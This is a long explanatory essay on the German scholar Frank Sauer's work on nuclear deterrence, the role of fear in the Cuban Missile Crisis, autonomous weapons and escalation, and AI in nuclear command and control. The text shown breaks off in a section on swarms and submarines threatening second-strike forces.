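# Frank Sauer on military AI, nuclear command and control and strategic stability

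## Nuclear deterrence, strategic stability and Sauer's historical study of fear

Frank Sauer is a German scholar of international relations who writes on nuclear weapons and military technology. He is head of research at the Metis Institute for Strategy and Foresight, part of the Bundeswehr University Munich, a university of the German armed forces. He thinks AI endangers nuclear stability mainly by speeding up conventional war and giving conventional weapons new ways to threaten nuclear forces, and he is less worried about a computer taking over the launch decision.

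According to the institute's page *PD Dr. Frank Sauer*, Sauer earned his doctorate in Frankfurt and his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, in Munich. In 2022 he and the political scientist Elvira Rosert won the Bernard Brodie Prize for research on regulating autonomy in weapons. His *List of Publications* begins with terrorism and nuclear weapons in the 2000s, and by 2012 he was also writing about armed drones. The four works most relevant here are the book *Atomic Anxiety* (2015), an article on autonomous weapons with the physicist Jürgen Altmann (2017), a study of deterrence for his institute (2025), and the chapter "Nuclear risk redux" in SIPRI (2019), a volume on AI and nuclear risk from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

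### Deterrence and the problem of control

Deterrence means convincing an adversary that an attack would bring it more harm than gain. In the Metis study *Deterrence* (2025), Sauer divides deterrence into hardware, the military means to hit back at least as hard, and software, a threat that the adversary believes. A defender can also reduce what an attack would achieve through hardened targets, shelters and good defences. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, and they call the threat of retaliation deterrence by punishment.

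Denial can work against conventional forces, but it mostly fails against intercontinental missiles. The warheads are small, fast and cold, interceptors have to hit them outside the atmosphere, and an attacker can add warheads and decoys for less money than the defender spends on stopping them. Nuclear deterrence therefore depends on the threat of retaliation. Sauer illustrates the difference with Second World War bombers, some of which always got through. A capital city could survive a few bombers carrying conventional bombs, but one carrying a nuclear weapon would destroy it.

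A state has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. This was hard to achieve early in the nuclear age, when a surprise attack could destroy bombers on the ground. From the 1960s, long-range missiles made it easier, especially those on submarines. In theory, neither side strikes first if it cannot rule out devastating retaliation. Strategists disagree about how many weapons this takes. Some want parity with the rival, while others accept "minimal deterrence", for which Sauer considers France, with about 300 warheads, the nearest real example. The United States goes well beyond the minimum. To make its protection of allies credible, it plans to limit damage to itself if a war with Russia escalates, by using conventional and nuclear weapons to hit Russia's nuclear forces before they can be launched. Russia sees such a plan as a threat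 to its second-strike capability.

A state that fears losing its weapons in this way may decide to launch on warning, which means firing its own missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, put the time available at 10 to 30 minutes. They trace the Cold War pressure to launch on warning largely to missiles with several independently aimed warheads. One such missile could threaten several of the other side's missiles in their silos, so the side that fired first stood to gain.

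Nuclear command and control is constrained by the same few minutes. It comprises the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state receives warning and orders or withholds the use of its nuclear weapons. The Metis study describes a conflict between two objectives. The weapons must be usable within minutes once the leadership wants them, or the threat of retaliation is not credible. They must also never go off by accident or be used without authority. Specialists call these requirements positive and negative control, and many measures that help one hurt the other. Requiring a second officer's agreement or confirmation from another sensor takes time that a state under attack may not have. Sauer offers no solution and says that deterrence practice struggles with this conflict too.

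### Strategic stability and autonomous weapons

The usual terms for judging whether a new weapon strengthens or weakens stability come from the Cold War. In *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions, examined President Reagan's plan for a defence against ballistic missiles. The report has a chapter on crisis stability and arms-race stability, and Altmann and Sauer build on the office's 1985 definitions.

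Arms-race stability concerns the effect of a planned deployment on the "scope and pace of the arms race". The office would call a deployment destabilising if it is likely to provoke a response that is likely to make the first side deploy still more. Crisis stability is the degree to which the characteristics of the forces reduce the incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. A weapon is destabilising in this sense if it adds a strong incentive to strike, and particularly to "attack quickly before there is much time to collect reliable information". This definition includes time pressure, on which much of Sauer's later argument about AI depends.

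Altmann and Sauer widen the second dimension to include escalation from peace to war and, once a war has begun, from conventional to nuclear weapons. They also apply it to conventional forces, citing the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, whose signatories wanted to remove the capability for surprise attack. The two dimensions affect each other. The race for better missiles produced multiple warheads, which made crises more dangerous, and worry about surviving a first strike gave the superpowers a reason to build nuclear submarines.

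The Metis study mentions the "stability-instability paradox", in which two nuclear rivals may fight more small or indirect wars because both are sure that neither will go to extremes over a limited interest. Conventional war between nuclear powers therefore remains possible even when deterrence works as the theory requires, and Sauer expects AI to do most of its damage in conventional war.

Altmann and Sauer follow a 2012 Pentagon directive in defining autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. They distinguish these from older automatic defences, which shoot down incoming missiles or mortar shells. The older systems are fixed in place or mounted on ships and trailers, and they repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits. An autonomous system would operate for longer, in open and changing surroundings,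 against various kinds of target, which can include people. They concede that many real systems fall in between. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and they conclude that the strategic risks justify a critical stance.

### Atomic Anxiety and the puzzle of non-use

Sauer developed his thinking about nuclear crises before that article, in a book that does not discuss robots. Sauer (2015), *Atomic Anxiety*, starts from a question that the American general Carl Spaatz asked after Hiroshima and Nagasaki: would it not be odd if these were the only two atomic bombs ever dropped? No one has dropped another in war. The United States did not use nuclear weapons even in its long and bloody conventional war in Vietnam, although by then it had small tactical ones designed for the battlefield.

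Luck is one explanation for why nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945. Robert McNamara, who was US defence secretary during the Cuban Missile Crisis, later wrote with the historian James Blight that "in the end we lucked out". Sauer allows that luck may have played a larger part than anyone likes to admit, but he finds a lucky streak of seventy years hard to believe. Scholars have two better-developed explanations, deterrence and the nuclear taboo, which is the political scientist Nina Tannenwald's term for the shared revulsion against using nuclear weapons. Sauer objects to the method behind both, because researchers cannot observe what caused something not to happen. He argues that advocates of each theory therefore collect cases that fit it and lose sight of how leaders decided not to use the weapons.

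Sauer instead asks what non-use meant to the people who had to decide. He studied presidential decision-making in the Berlin and Cuba crises using qualitative analysis software, with which a researcher attaches codes to passages of text. He took some codes from existing theories, to see how deterrence and taboo appeared in the sources, and developed others as he read. His main case is the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 16 October 1962, American aerial surveillance confirmed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and for thirteen days, according to Process History's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (2022), the two superpowers were on the brink of nuclear war. President Kennedy privately put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

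From his first round of analysis, Sauer concluded that deterrence and the moral obligations of the taboo place conflicting demands on decision-makers. He also suspected that fear mattered more than either theory accounted for. He pursued this idea in histories of nuclear culture and research on emotions, then analyzed his sources again. He found that people coped with fear either by trying to transform the situation at once or by taking pragmatic measures step by step.

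Sauer called the underlying emotion Atomic Anxiety, a name he borrowed from the historian Paul Boyer. He restated the idea in an essay for the workshop proceedings of Hahn, Scouras and colleagues (2020), *Responding to North Korean Nuclear First Use*, where he defines it as "the visceral fear of death en masse in nuclear war", which people experience collectively. He writes that this fear makes deterrence and the taboo intelligible but does not cause them, much as the rules of chess make checkmate possible without causing anyone to lose. Deterrence uses the fear against an opponent, while the taboo is one's own fear turned into a firm conviction that nobody should use these weapons.

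Sauer derives his most contested claim from this. Practising deterrence sustains mutual fear, which strengthens the taboo, and the taboo weakens the leader's resolve to threaten nuclear use, on which deterrence depends. Tannenwald argues nearly the reverse for relations between nuclear powers in the same volume of Hahn and colleagues. She argues that the taboo has reinforced deterrence there because norms strengthen the restraint that both sides need, and she cites the arms-control agreements in which Washington and Moscow wrote that restraint down. She thinks the taboo undermines deterrence only towards states without nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam, which American nuclear weapons did not deter.

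The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because Sauer asks whether a president can make a nuclear threat and mean it, while Tannenwald asks whether two nuclear powers can coexist. A norm could easily make threats less believable while also making the relationship calmer.

Sauer gives good reasons for studying the United States, because it is the only country to have used nuclear weapons, the rival theories draw on its history, and some of the sources he needed exist only there. Still, the study cannot establish what Soviet leaders felt in 1962, let alone what Chinese, Indian or North Korean leaders would feel now. Presidents also speak for a purpose, in front of advisers and the public, so their language is better evidence of what they thought worth saying than of why they decided as they did. Both crises ended without nuclear use, so there is no frightened president who did use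 the weapon to compare with Kennedy, and the cases cannot show how much difference fear made. The claim that fear is a precondition rather than a cause avoids this problem but is hard to refute. Sauer calls the work an initial charting of the terrain and asks for further research.

*Driving Toward Nuclear War* (2025), an article from the University of Chicago, attributes the approach to the brink in the Cuban missile crisis to dynamics between institutions, including the effects of moving military units from peacetime routines to deployment in the field. This need not contradict Sauer, because fear may have helped both leaders to stop even if routines may have carried them towards a war over fairly small stakes.

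Reviewers praised *Atomic Anxiety*, at least in the passages its publisher selected. Paige Cone (2018) called it groundbreaking. Rosert (2016), who later became Sauer's co-author, praised its handling of method and thought that its attention to individuals and their emotions opened new perspectives for research on norms. Tannenwald's endorsement is more telling because the book attacks her theory. She called its claim that the taboo undermines deterrence an important challenge, though her contribution to the later workshop suggests that the book did not change her mind.

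### The game of chicken and the ladder of violence

Ten years later, Sauer returned to the subject in the Metis study, which he wrote for a wider readership. It sets out two models of how a state can make a nuclear threat believable when carrying it out would be suicidal.

In the model of escalating risk, a crisis is a contest of nerve. Sauer explains it through the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car wins, since only the other can now prevent the crash. Some textbook arithmetic, which Sauer does not use, shows why this might work between states. Suppose a leader gains G if the rival gives way, loses L by giving way, and loses D in a nuclear war, and let p be the chance that standing firm ends in war. Giving way is then the better choice as soon as

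p > (G + L) / (G + D).

If the loss from war is a thousand times as large as G or L, the threshold is about 0.2 per cent, so a very small risk of war should be enough to deter. The model therefore leads to strange advice that a state gains by making its opponent believe that it might launch because of a false alarm, or that its leader might be mad enough to strike. Sauer objects that after a few repetitions nobody believes a leader who pretends to be mad, especially when the dispute does not threaten a state's existence.

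The model of escalating violence grew partly out of that weakness. It takes mutual destruction for granted and leaves it out of the threat. A state fights a limited war and inflicts damage step by step, until the opponent decides that the original war aims are not worth the damage. This looks more plausible at first glance, Sauer writes, but it relies on a cornered opponent not using nuclear weapons. It also presupposes that both sides recognize the same steps of escalation and know which step the other has reached. And the destruction a state has already caused can't be withdrawn like a threat, and makes peace harder to reach.

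Both models assume that leaders calculate. Sauer points out that early writers on deterrence gave fear as much weight as calculation, and that later theory paid less attention to emotion. He argues that in historical case studies, leaders in crises almost never put the extreme pressure on their opponents that the models recommend, and that caution, prudence and fear were far more common. The game of chicken also leaves out third parties, rewards for ending a crisis and the possibility of compromise. In practice, signals do not always get through as intended, and payoff tables do not capture differences among officials, institutions and cultures. Sauer's main example is again the Cuban Missile Crisis, so the study is better read as an application of the older argument than as separate evidence for it.

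His last and most fundamental objection is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, so there is no observable effect to trace back to deterrence. War may have been avoided because of deterrence or in spite of it. The same doubt applies to the taboo and to fear. Sauer seems to have become more careful on this point. In the book, the taboo and deterrence worked against each other, while the 2025 study puts the taboo in a footnote and refers to a "complex interaction" between the two.

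### From frightened leaders to machines

The notes to the 2017 article and the 2019 chapter do not cite Sauer's book *Atomic Anxiety*, and Altmann and Sauer name it only in the line that introduces the authors. The 2025 study forecasts that conventional and nuclear forces will increasingly overlap, but the forecast concerns precision weapons and unmanned systems, not emotion. The connection drawn below between the book and his work on AI is therefore an inference from his writings.

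If fear made leaders hesitate during the 1962 missile crisis, a weapon that cannot be afraid lacks one of the restraints on escalation. Altmann and Sauer report an opposing argument from supporters of autonomous weapons, who say that machines feel neither fear nor stress, do not overreact and can hold their fire because they have no instinct of self-preservation. That may well be true at a checkpoint or in a street fight, where a frightened soldier shoots too soon. Fear among leaders is different. During the missile crisis, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, and his colleagues were afraid of what their own decisions might set off. Bundy distinguished this from the fear of a foot soldier about to hit the beach.

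Fear doesn't reliably restrain people, which weakens this inference, and it can also push them to act quickly. Fear of a first strike drove the superpowers towards launching on warning. In the essay for Hahn and colleagues, Sauer himself observes that some people respond to fear with flight and others with fight. He had little doubt that President Trump would take a nuclear option if offered one after a North Korean nuclear attack.

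A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. Sauer worries mainly about autonomous weapons in conventional war, where human leaders still control the nuclear weapons and are presumably as frightened as their predecessors. Those leaders could lose the time they need for fear to make them reconsider, which Kennedy had during the thirteen days of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Altmann and Sauer expect armed forces to build autonomous weapons precisely because they would react faster than any human operator can.

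## Argument from analogy: how machine speed could start or widen a war

When Altmann and Sauer published their article in 2017, autonomous weapons were "not yet operational". They had no battles between such weapons to study, so they reasoned from Cold War crises, the remotely controlled drones of the day and accidents with commercial software. Autonomous weapons now appear to have been used in combat. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports that ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine in 2024, probably the first time such weapons had killed anyone. But those drones were attacking soldiers, and the 2017 article is mostly about two autonomous forces facing each other.

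### From a faster weapon to an unintended war

The argument starts from the tactical advantage of reacting quickly, which can decide the fight in air combat. Unmanned aircraft can also make turns that no human pilot could endure. But remote control slows a drone's reactions, because its data has to reach the operator and the command has to travel back. An enemy may also jam or hijack the link. Altmann and Sauer expect communication delays of up to a few seconds, and a few minutes if the operator needs to think. A weapon that decides for itself avoids both delays.

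Once one side has such weapons, its rivals have a reason to follow. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only "in things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber or electronic warfare. He added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. Altmann and Sauer conclude that people would at best keep general oversight while software controlled the fighting.

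Each side would presumably write its software without seeing the other's, so armed forces could not test or train for an encounter between the two systems. Nobody could work out all the possible outcomes in advance, and prediction would not get much easier with time. According to Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, a more adaptable weapon would easily defeat a perfectly predictable one, so armed forces have to accept some unpredictability. They will also keep replacing their systems, and what they learn from a clash between two old ones may not apply to the replacements.

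The main example in the 2017 article is a severe political crisis in which two swarms, groups of drones that coordinate among themselves, operate close together. One swarm's software misclassifies a glint of sunlight as the flame of a rocket. If the attack were real, waiting could mean losing the swarm, so the software fires back. The other swarm, now under real attack, responds. A sudden movement by the other side or a malfunction could start the same sequence.

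The danger depends on how much time there is to discover the mistake. A person can act as a check only if

link delay + thinking time < warning time.

Suppose the link takes three seconds and the officer thinks for three minutes, a total of 183 seconds. During the Cold War, bombers and cruise missiles took several hours to arrive and ballistic missiles 10 to 30 minutes, or 600 to 1,800 seconds, so there was time to double-check. Swarms at close range would leave a split second. *Speed kills! Why we need to hit the brakes on “killer robots”* (2016), an earlier blog version of the argument, allows slightly more time, the flight time of a missile between the swarms, which it puts at seconds. Either way, the link delay alone could use up the time.

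The example only works if the swarms are close together. Drones flying at 200 kilometres an hour take 15 minutes to cover 50 kilometres, about as long as some ballistic missiles take to arrive. Two governments that kept their swarms apart could therefore regain much of the lost time, unless the drones carried fast missiles. The example also depends on the software, because a state could program its swarm to take the first hit and wait for orders. Altmann and Sauer expect many of these drones to be cheap and disposable, so losing a hundred of them might seem better than starting a war. That rule would be harder to accept if the swarm were protecting a ship or a headquarters.

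### Bookshops, stock exchanges and false alarms

Altmann and Sauer write that runaway interactions between algorithms already happen regularly in civilian life. They deny having simply deduced the danger from systems theory or from "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for unavoidable failures in some complex systems.

In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon rose to $23.7 million within weeks, because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. If one seller always charges *a* times the rival's price and the rival charges *b* times the first seller's, each round multiplies the price by *ab*, so it grows without limit whenever *ab* is greater than 1. Neither rule looks dangerous alone, and neither seller wanted the result. The case supports the claim that separately written programs can combine in ways their owners did not foresee,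 but not the claim about speed, because the price climbed for weeks, long enough for anyone who looked to correct it, and one of the sellers eventually did. Nobody had bought the book, so no harm was done, whereas a shot is harder to take back than a price.

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is a better comparison. Share indices and the share prices of important companies collapsed on the New York Stock Exchange, and high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell far faster than people can, played an essential part. Leys also makes this comparison, describing trading programs caught in a tit-for-tat sell-off that is over before anyone understands it. The trading programs were fast and belonged to competitors, and the same would be true of the programs controlling two opposing swarms.

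The crash was stopped by "circuit breakers", rules under which the authorities suspend trading. Altmann and Sauer point out that the analogy fails here, because a stock market has an authority that can enforce the same rules on everyone and international politics does not. A government that halts only its own swarm leaves it exposed to the enemy's. Circuit breakers have not fully solved the problem in finance either. As of 2017, small crashes and interventions were happening every day. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2020) also doubts that circuit breakers will solve all the problems caused by the speed of AI systems.

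In another respect, the market comparison makes war look too likely. Trading programs trade all day, which gives an error many chances to spread. Two swarms might watch each other for weeks without firing, and their owners could require strong evidence of an attack before the swarms fire. The frequency of small stock market crashes is therefore no guide to how often swarms would start shooting by mistake.

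The third comparison is with nuclear early warning. Both superpowers received false indications of nuclear attack several times during the Cold War. Sunlight reflected off clouds caused one false alarm, and someone caused another by accidentally feeding training tapes into the warning system. Each time, people checked again, found the mistake and held back. The sun glint in the swarm example is quite realistic, since sensors have made a similar error before. The cases also support the view that time to reconsider is valuable.

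The Cold War false alarms do not show how reliable people are as a check. The known cases were always likely to be ones that ended well, because if an alarm had led to nuclear war, there might be nobody left to draw the lesson. People also perform worse with less time. Leys mentions the American Patriot air-defence system, which fired on friendly forces during the Iraq War. Its operators had been trained to trust the software in situations that demanded superhuman reactions. In addition, no enemy computer was reacting to the Cold War warning systems, so the step from a false alarm to a runaway exchange still depends on the comparison with markets.

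### Deliberate attack and the spread of the weapons

Altmann and Sauer also argue that autonomous weapons would give states stronger reasons to attack deliberately, including by surprise. Unmanned systems keep soldiers out of danger, which lowers the political risk of using force, especially in democracies. Small drones can also be cheap. In 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix micro-drones, which fighter jets can release in flight and which are meant to be 3D-printed in large batches. Swarms are hard to stop because they can attack from many directions at once and keep going after losing some of their drones.

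A small drone carries a few hundred grams of explosive at most, but that could be enough to kill a political leader or damage an antenna. The authors concede that none of these factors is radically new by itself, and that states do not use a weapon more readily just because it is cheap, but they expect the combination to give an advantage to whoever attacks first. They also name nuclear delivery and command systems as possible targets. Sauer returned to this danger in his 2019 SIPRI chapter.

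Swarms may favour the attacker only for a while. In a special issue on new technologies and stability, reviewed by Grauer (2020) in *Article Review 137*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe model what happens as both sides keep investing. They find that more investment in cyber weapons helps the attacker at first and the defender later, and they suggest that drone swarms could follow the same pattern. This is only partly reassuring, because a state that expected the shift would have a reason to strike before the defence caught up.

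Altmann and Sauer limit their claim about escalation to conflicts in which both sides have autonomous weapons. If only one side has them, there is no opposing software to interact with. The limit makes sense for accidents but less sense for the argument about deliberate attack, since a swarm is probably most tempting against an enemy that has nothing similar.

Much therefore depends on how widely the weapons spread. Altmann and Sauer expect them to spread easily and set off an arms race. The number of countries with armed drones rose from two in 2001 to ten in 2016, and making such a drone autonomous largely requires software, which others can copy or steal. The sensors come from civilian industry. The price of lidar units, the laser sensors used in many self-driving cars, had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Altmann and Sauer write that even in 2017 a remotely controlled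 drone could be converted to fire whenever a simple program recognised a pattern, and that a terrorist group might not mind if the program was often wrong.

Leys rejects the popular prediction that autonomous weapons will become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow. The Kalashnikov spread because it was simple, cheap and almost unbreakable, and advanced autonomous weapons are none of these. He expects only the most technologically advanced armed forces to have effective ones in the near and medium term. This is a fair objection to the fear that everyone will have capable killer robots, but it does little to weaken the swarm example, because the states Leys expects to have the weapons include the great powers whose crises worried Altmann and Sauer.

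### Would armed forces take the risk?

The best-known alternative view comes from the American political scientist Michael Horowitz's 2019 article "When Speed Kills". According to Grauer's summary, Horowitz agrees that fast weapons could tempt a state to strike first, but a leader who doubts the weapons will work and does not know how the enemy's are programmed to respond may prefer not to. Horowitz thinks progress towards autonomous weapons is unlikely to upset peacetime stability in the short term, but is less sure about the long term. An arms race could follow if fear of what rivals are building outweighed officers' reluctance to field unproven systems.

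Altmann and Sauer argue that unpredictability makes accidents likely, while for Horowitz it also makes leaders careful. Horowitz is more convincing on deliberate attack, where a person makes the decision and doubt can deter them. Doubt could also persuade a government not to send a swarm into the area, but it can't restrain a swarm that is already in the air and has mistaken the sun for a rocket.

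Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives more reasons to expect such care. Armed forces want their weapons to work and test them strictly, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. He also explains when care might fail. People tend to overrate a new technology at first, which would be the dangerous period, and then, after disappointments, to trust it less than it deserves. Horowitz also takes the speed of conventional war seriously, because a government that feared losing before it had time to think might prepare to launch its nuclear weapons on warning, or authorise commanders in advance to use them. He admits there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question.

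Sauer comes closest to answering this in an interview, International Reports' *There’s a danger that things operating at machine speed can spin out*. He agrees that the leading powers understand the risk, and mentions that Chinese writers use the term "battlefield singularity" for the point at which human thought can no longer keep up with the fighting. But a state that cannot be sure its opponent will refrain from building killer robots will still conclude that it had better build them itself. Its worry about the opponent's weapons may therefore outweigh its caution about its own. Hansen and Sauer (2019), in *Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, apply similar reasoning to the United States and find that its pursuit of autonomy brings no gain in security in the medium or long term.

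Leys disputes a later step in the argument, which concerns what happens after the first shot. In one of his five scenarios, an American F-35 fighter flies through disputed airspace with four autonomous escorts. A Chinese drone comes too close, and one of the escorts rams it. Both governments protest and send more patrols, but no pilot has died and there is little public demand for revenge. Leys concludes that autonomous weapons may make such crises "more likely but less dangerous". He notes that in 2016 Americans were outraged when Iran detained ten US sailors but hardly reacted when China seized an American underwater drone. Two incidents involving different countries do not prove much, but they are evidence of how people behaved.

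In another scenario a Russian air-defence system shoots down a Turkish military jet carrying politicians, and Moscow blames a malfunction. It may not matter whether this is true, because the claim lets everyone back down without losing face. As Leys puts it, "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." He acknowledges that this does not always work, since a government may retaliate for an accident to protect its credibility. His last scenario resembles the one Altmann and Sauer fear. An American drone fires first on a Chinese air-defence radar, the clash destroys both machines and their records, and war follows. After a ceasefire an autonomous submarine that has lost contact with its commanders sinks a Chinese cruiser, and the peace talks collapse.

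These cases are invented, like the clash of swarms, and cannot show which ending is more probable. They do show that the 2017 article passes quickly over the step from an exchange of fire to a war. Software might start the exchange in a second, but governments would usually have to decide to turn it into a war, and they might still have hours or days to do so. The article's argument is strongest where the first exchange destroys something that a government cannot do without.

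### From a ban to rules for human control

Altmann and Sauer wanted a binding international treaty that would prohibit the deployment and use of autonomous weapons before states had them. They considered a moratorium, which they thought too easy to break, and a code of conduct, which would do nothing for stability. They also considered an agreement among the leading powers to limit encounters between swarms and to exclude nuclear weapons as targets. This would have addressed their worry about escalation most directly, but they thought states would refuse to give up so much military capability. A complete ban would require those states to give up even more, but Altmann and Sauer preferred it, mainly because it would also deal with the legal and ethical objections.

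Verification would be difficult, because an autonomous drone and a remotely controlled one can look identical. The difference may be a single software setting, which a state could change back minutes after an inspection. Altmann and Sauer therefore proposed checking after the event, using "glass boxes". Each weapon would record the data passing between it and its operators. The state would hold the record, while the box stored the time and a hash. The hash is a short code calculated from the record, and it would no longer match if someone altered the record. If others suspected that a machine had attacked by itself, the state would have to give the encrypted record to an international organisation. Discussing a similar American idea, Leys objects that a report after the event is of limited use if the malfunction has already led to fighting. A glass box could deter cheating on a treaty, but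 it could not stop a fight between two swarms.

Sauer's view of the remedy has changed since then. In 2017 he and Altmann still treated autonomous weapons as a new type of weapon that was yet to come. In a 2018 working paper for Germany's Federal Academy for Security Policy (BAKS), Sauer wrote that autonomy does not create a new category of weapon. Some air-defence systems had long been capable of full autonomy, and hardly anyone had noticed. In *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen* (2023), he called autonomy in weapons neither new nor problematic in itself. He asked for a national German guideline and argued that such a guideline would bring no military disadvantage.

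In the subtitle of his 2020 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, Sauer calls multilateral regulation "difficult, yet imperative and feasible". He explained in the International Reports interview that rules should fit the situation. He would let a machine intercept an incoming projectile without human approval, but he wanted people to decide on planned attacks that may cost lives. He did not know whether anyone could verify compliance with such rules, and said that research had hardly begun.

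Altmann and Sauer already made part of this argument in 2017, when they wanted to regulate a military practice rather than the technology. In their notes, they also mention possible exceptions for missile defence. Such exceptions fit the argument about escalation, because a system that fires an interceptor at a glint of sunlight only wastes the interceptor, whereas one that fires at the supposed attacker may start a war. The rule would have to distinguish between these two kinds of system, and Altmann and Sauer note that some existing systems already target the source of incoming fire.

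In July 2026 Sauer publicly welcomed new rules on weapon autonomy. His list of publications has two pieces from that month, one of them written with Vanessa Vohs, with whom he had called for a German directive in 2022. The title of their 2026 piece translates as "Bye bye, human in the loop: (Finally) new rules for weapon autonomy". A "human in the loop" selects or approves each target, so the title suggests that Sauer no longer wants this as a general requirement. He had already given it up for incoming projectiles. The rules are probably the German defence ministry's guidelines, which the Bundestag research paper *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) discusses in one section. Wiegold (2026) reports in *UN und Rotes Kreuz dringen auf Regeln für autonome Waffensysteme* that the German armed forces' AI policy now includes human control that varies with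 the context, much as Sauer had recommended.

How much control remains will depend on how governments use that flexibility. Eckert found in *Autonome Waffen* (2026) that the German government considers it possible in principle to use weapons without human involvement and is pressing for more latitude abroad. Horowitz suggests a smaller step aimed at accidents, in which states would agree to exchange information about their autonomous systems. This agreement would be modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. When Altmann and Sauer wrote, 19 governments were calling for a ban. By November 2026, 128 states wanted to restrict the development of fully autonomous weapons, but that month's talks in Geneva ended with only a minimal consensus, according to taz's *Regeln für Killerroboter* (2026).

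## Scenario analysis: the 2019 SIPRI chapter on AI and nuclear risk

Sauer discussed the danger to nuclear forces more fully in "Military applications of artificial intelligence: Nuclear risk redux", a seven-page chapter in Boulanin (2019), *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. The book is an essay collection that grew out of a workshop in Stockholm. Sauer had no nuclear crisis involving AI to study, so he considered what the technology could do, chose some systems that were being tested, and asked how a nuclear power might react to them.

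### Machine learning in 2019

Sauer defined AI as software that automates tasks which used to require human intelligence. Most of the recent progress came from machine learning, in which a program learns a task by fitting a statistical model to data. Sauer was impressed by how well it recognised patterns in images, speech and text. But he called the technology "greedy", because it needed immense amounts of data, and "brittle", because it failed badly at tasks slightly different from those in its training. He also called it "opaque", because nobody could explain its outputs or correct them as a programmer corrects ordinary software. He thought armed forces should introduce AI slowly and carefully because of these limits, but they hoped it would soon improve almost everything they did.

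Armed forces wanted above all to speed up the targeting cycle, in which they find, fix, track, select and engage a target, then assess the result. Google was helping the Pentagon with the early steps through Project Maven, which analysed drone video automatically. Autonomous weapons speed up the later steps. Sauer counted one type in service by 2019, the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area and attacks air-defence radars.

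Sauer's description of machine learning as limited to "extremely narrow tasks" is out of date, since a single general-purpose model can now write software, interpret images and discuss military strategy. Models are still brittle, however, and their failures have become harder to predict. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 specialists. Several of them called current models "spiky", very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, which makes it hard to certify a model for general use. Opacity also remains a problem. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, writing for SIPRI (2025), worry that a commander may act on a recommendation without being able to see what context it leaves out.

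### The launch decision and the Petrov case

Sauer thought it "relatively safe to assume" that states would not fully automate the decision to use nuclear weapons in the foreseeable future. The nuclear sector is conservative, and a mistake could threaten human existence. He mentioned one historical exception, the Soviet Dead Hand, a system meant to allow retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. Its status and full scope were still unknown when he wrote.

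The Dead Hand suggests which states might be tempted to automate parts of their nuclear arsenals. In another chapter of Boulanin's volume, Michael Horowitz argues that countries unsure of their nuclear forces are the most likely to put nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles. American commanders had rejected the idea, while Russia was developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Poseidon would reportedly operate autonomously after launch, but a human could still order the launch, so it does not contradict Sauer's forecast. SIPRI reports that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly promised to keep the launch decision under human control.

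Sauer uses the Petrov case as a cautionary tale. In 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system indicated, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on watch, was supposed to alert his superiors to an attack, but he correctly reported a malfunction. He later explained that he doubted the alarm because the system was new, five missiles made no sense as a first strike, and he had a gut feeling that it was wrong.

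A calculation with invented numbers shows why doubt was reasonable. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. The system never misses a real attack, but it gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. The probability that an alarm is real is then

0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 per cent. Over 100,000 days the system would give about 100 false alarms and detect one attack. The number of missiles makes an attack less likely still. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually show a handful, the probability falls to about 1 in 10,000.

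Even if AI made false alarms a hundred times rarer, an alarm on an ordinary day would be no more likely to be real than false. A crisis would change the odds much more. If the chance of an attack that day were 1 in 100, about nine in ten alarms from the original system would be real, and an officer who reported a malfunction would probably be wrong. This makes Sauer's worry about conventional war more serious, because a war between nuclear powers would make false alarms easier to believe.

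Sauer concluded that machines would not match Petrov's judgment in the foreseeable future, which now looks like the weakest forecast in the chapter. A general-purpose model can flag that five missiles would be a strange way to start a nuclear war, and it can factor in that a sensor is new. SIPRI still maintained in 2025 that AI could not exercise doubt, but the harder problem is testing. No country has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack, so developers have only false alarms and simulations to test whether a model flags the right warnings as doubtful. Horowitz adds that a human on watch may be no protection if that person trusts the algorithm.

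### Swarms, submarines and the fear of losing a second strike

The chapter's central argument concerns entanglement, the overlap of conventional and nuclear forces, which allows non-nuclear means to threaten nuclear weapons or their command systems. In one of Sauer's two examples, swarms descended from the Perdix micro-drones might one day help find mobile missile launchers, which survive by moving and hiding. In the other, autonomous ships like Sea Hunter might detect and follow submarines carrying nuclear missiles. The US Navy was testing Sea Hunter, a three-hulled ship that had already sailed to Hawaii and back.

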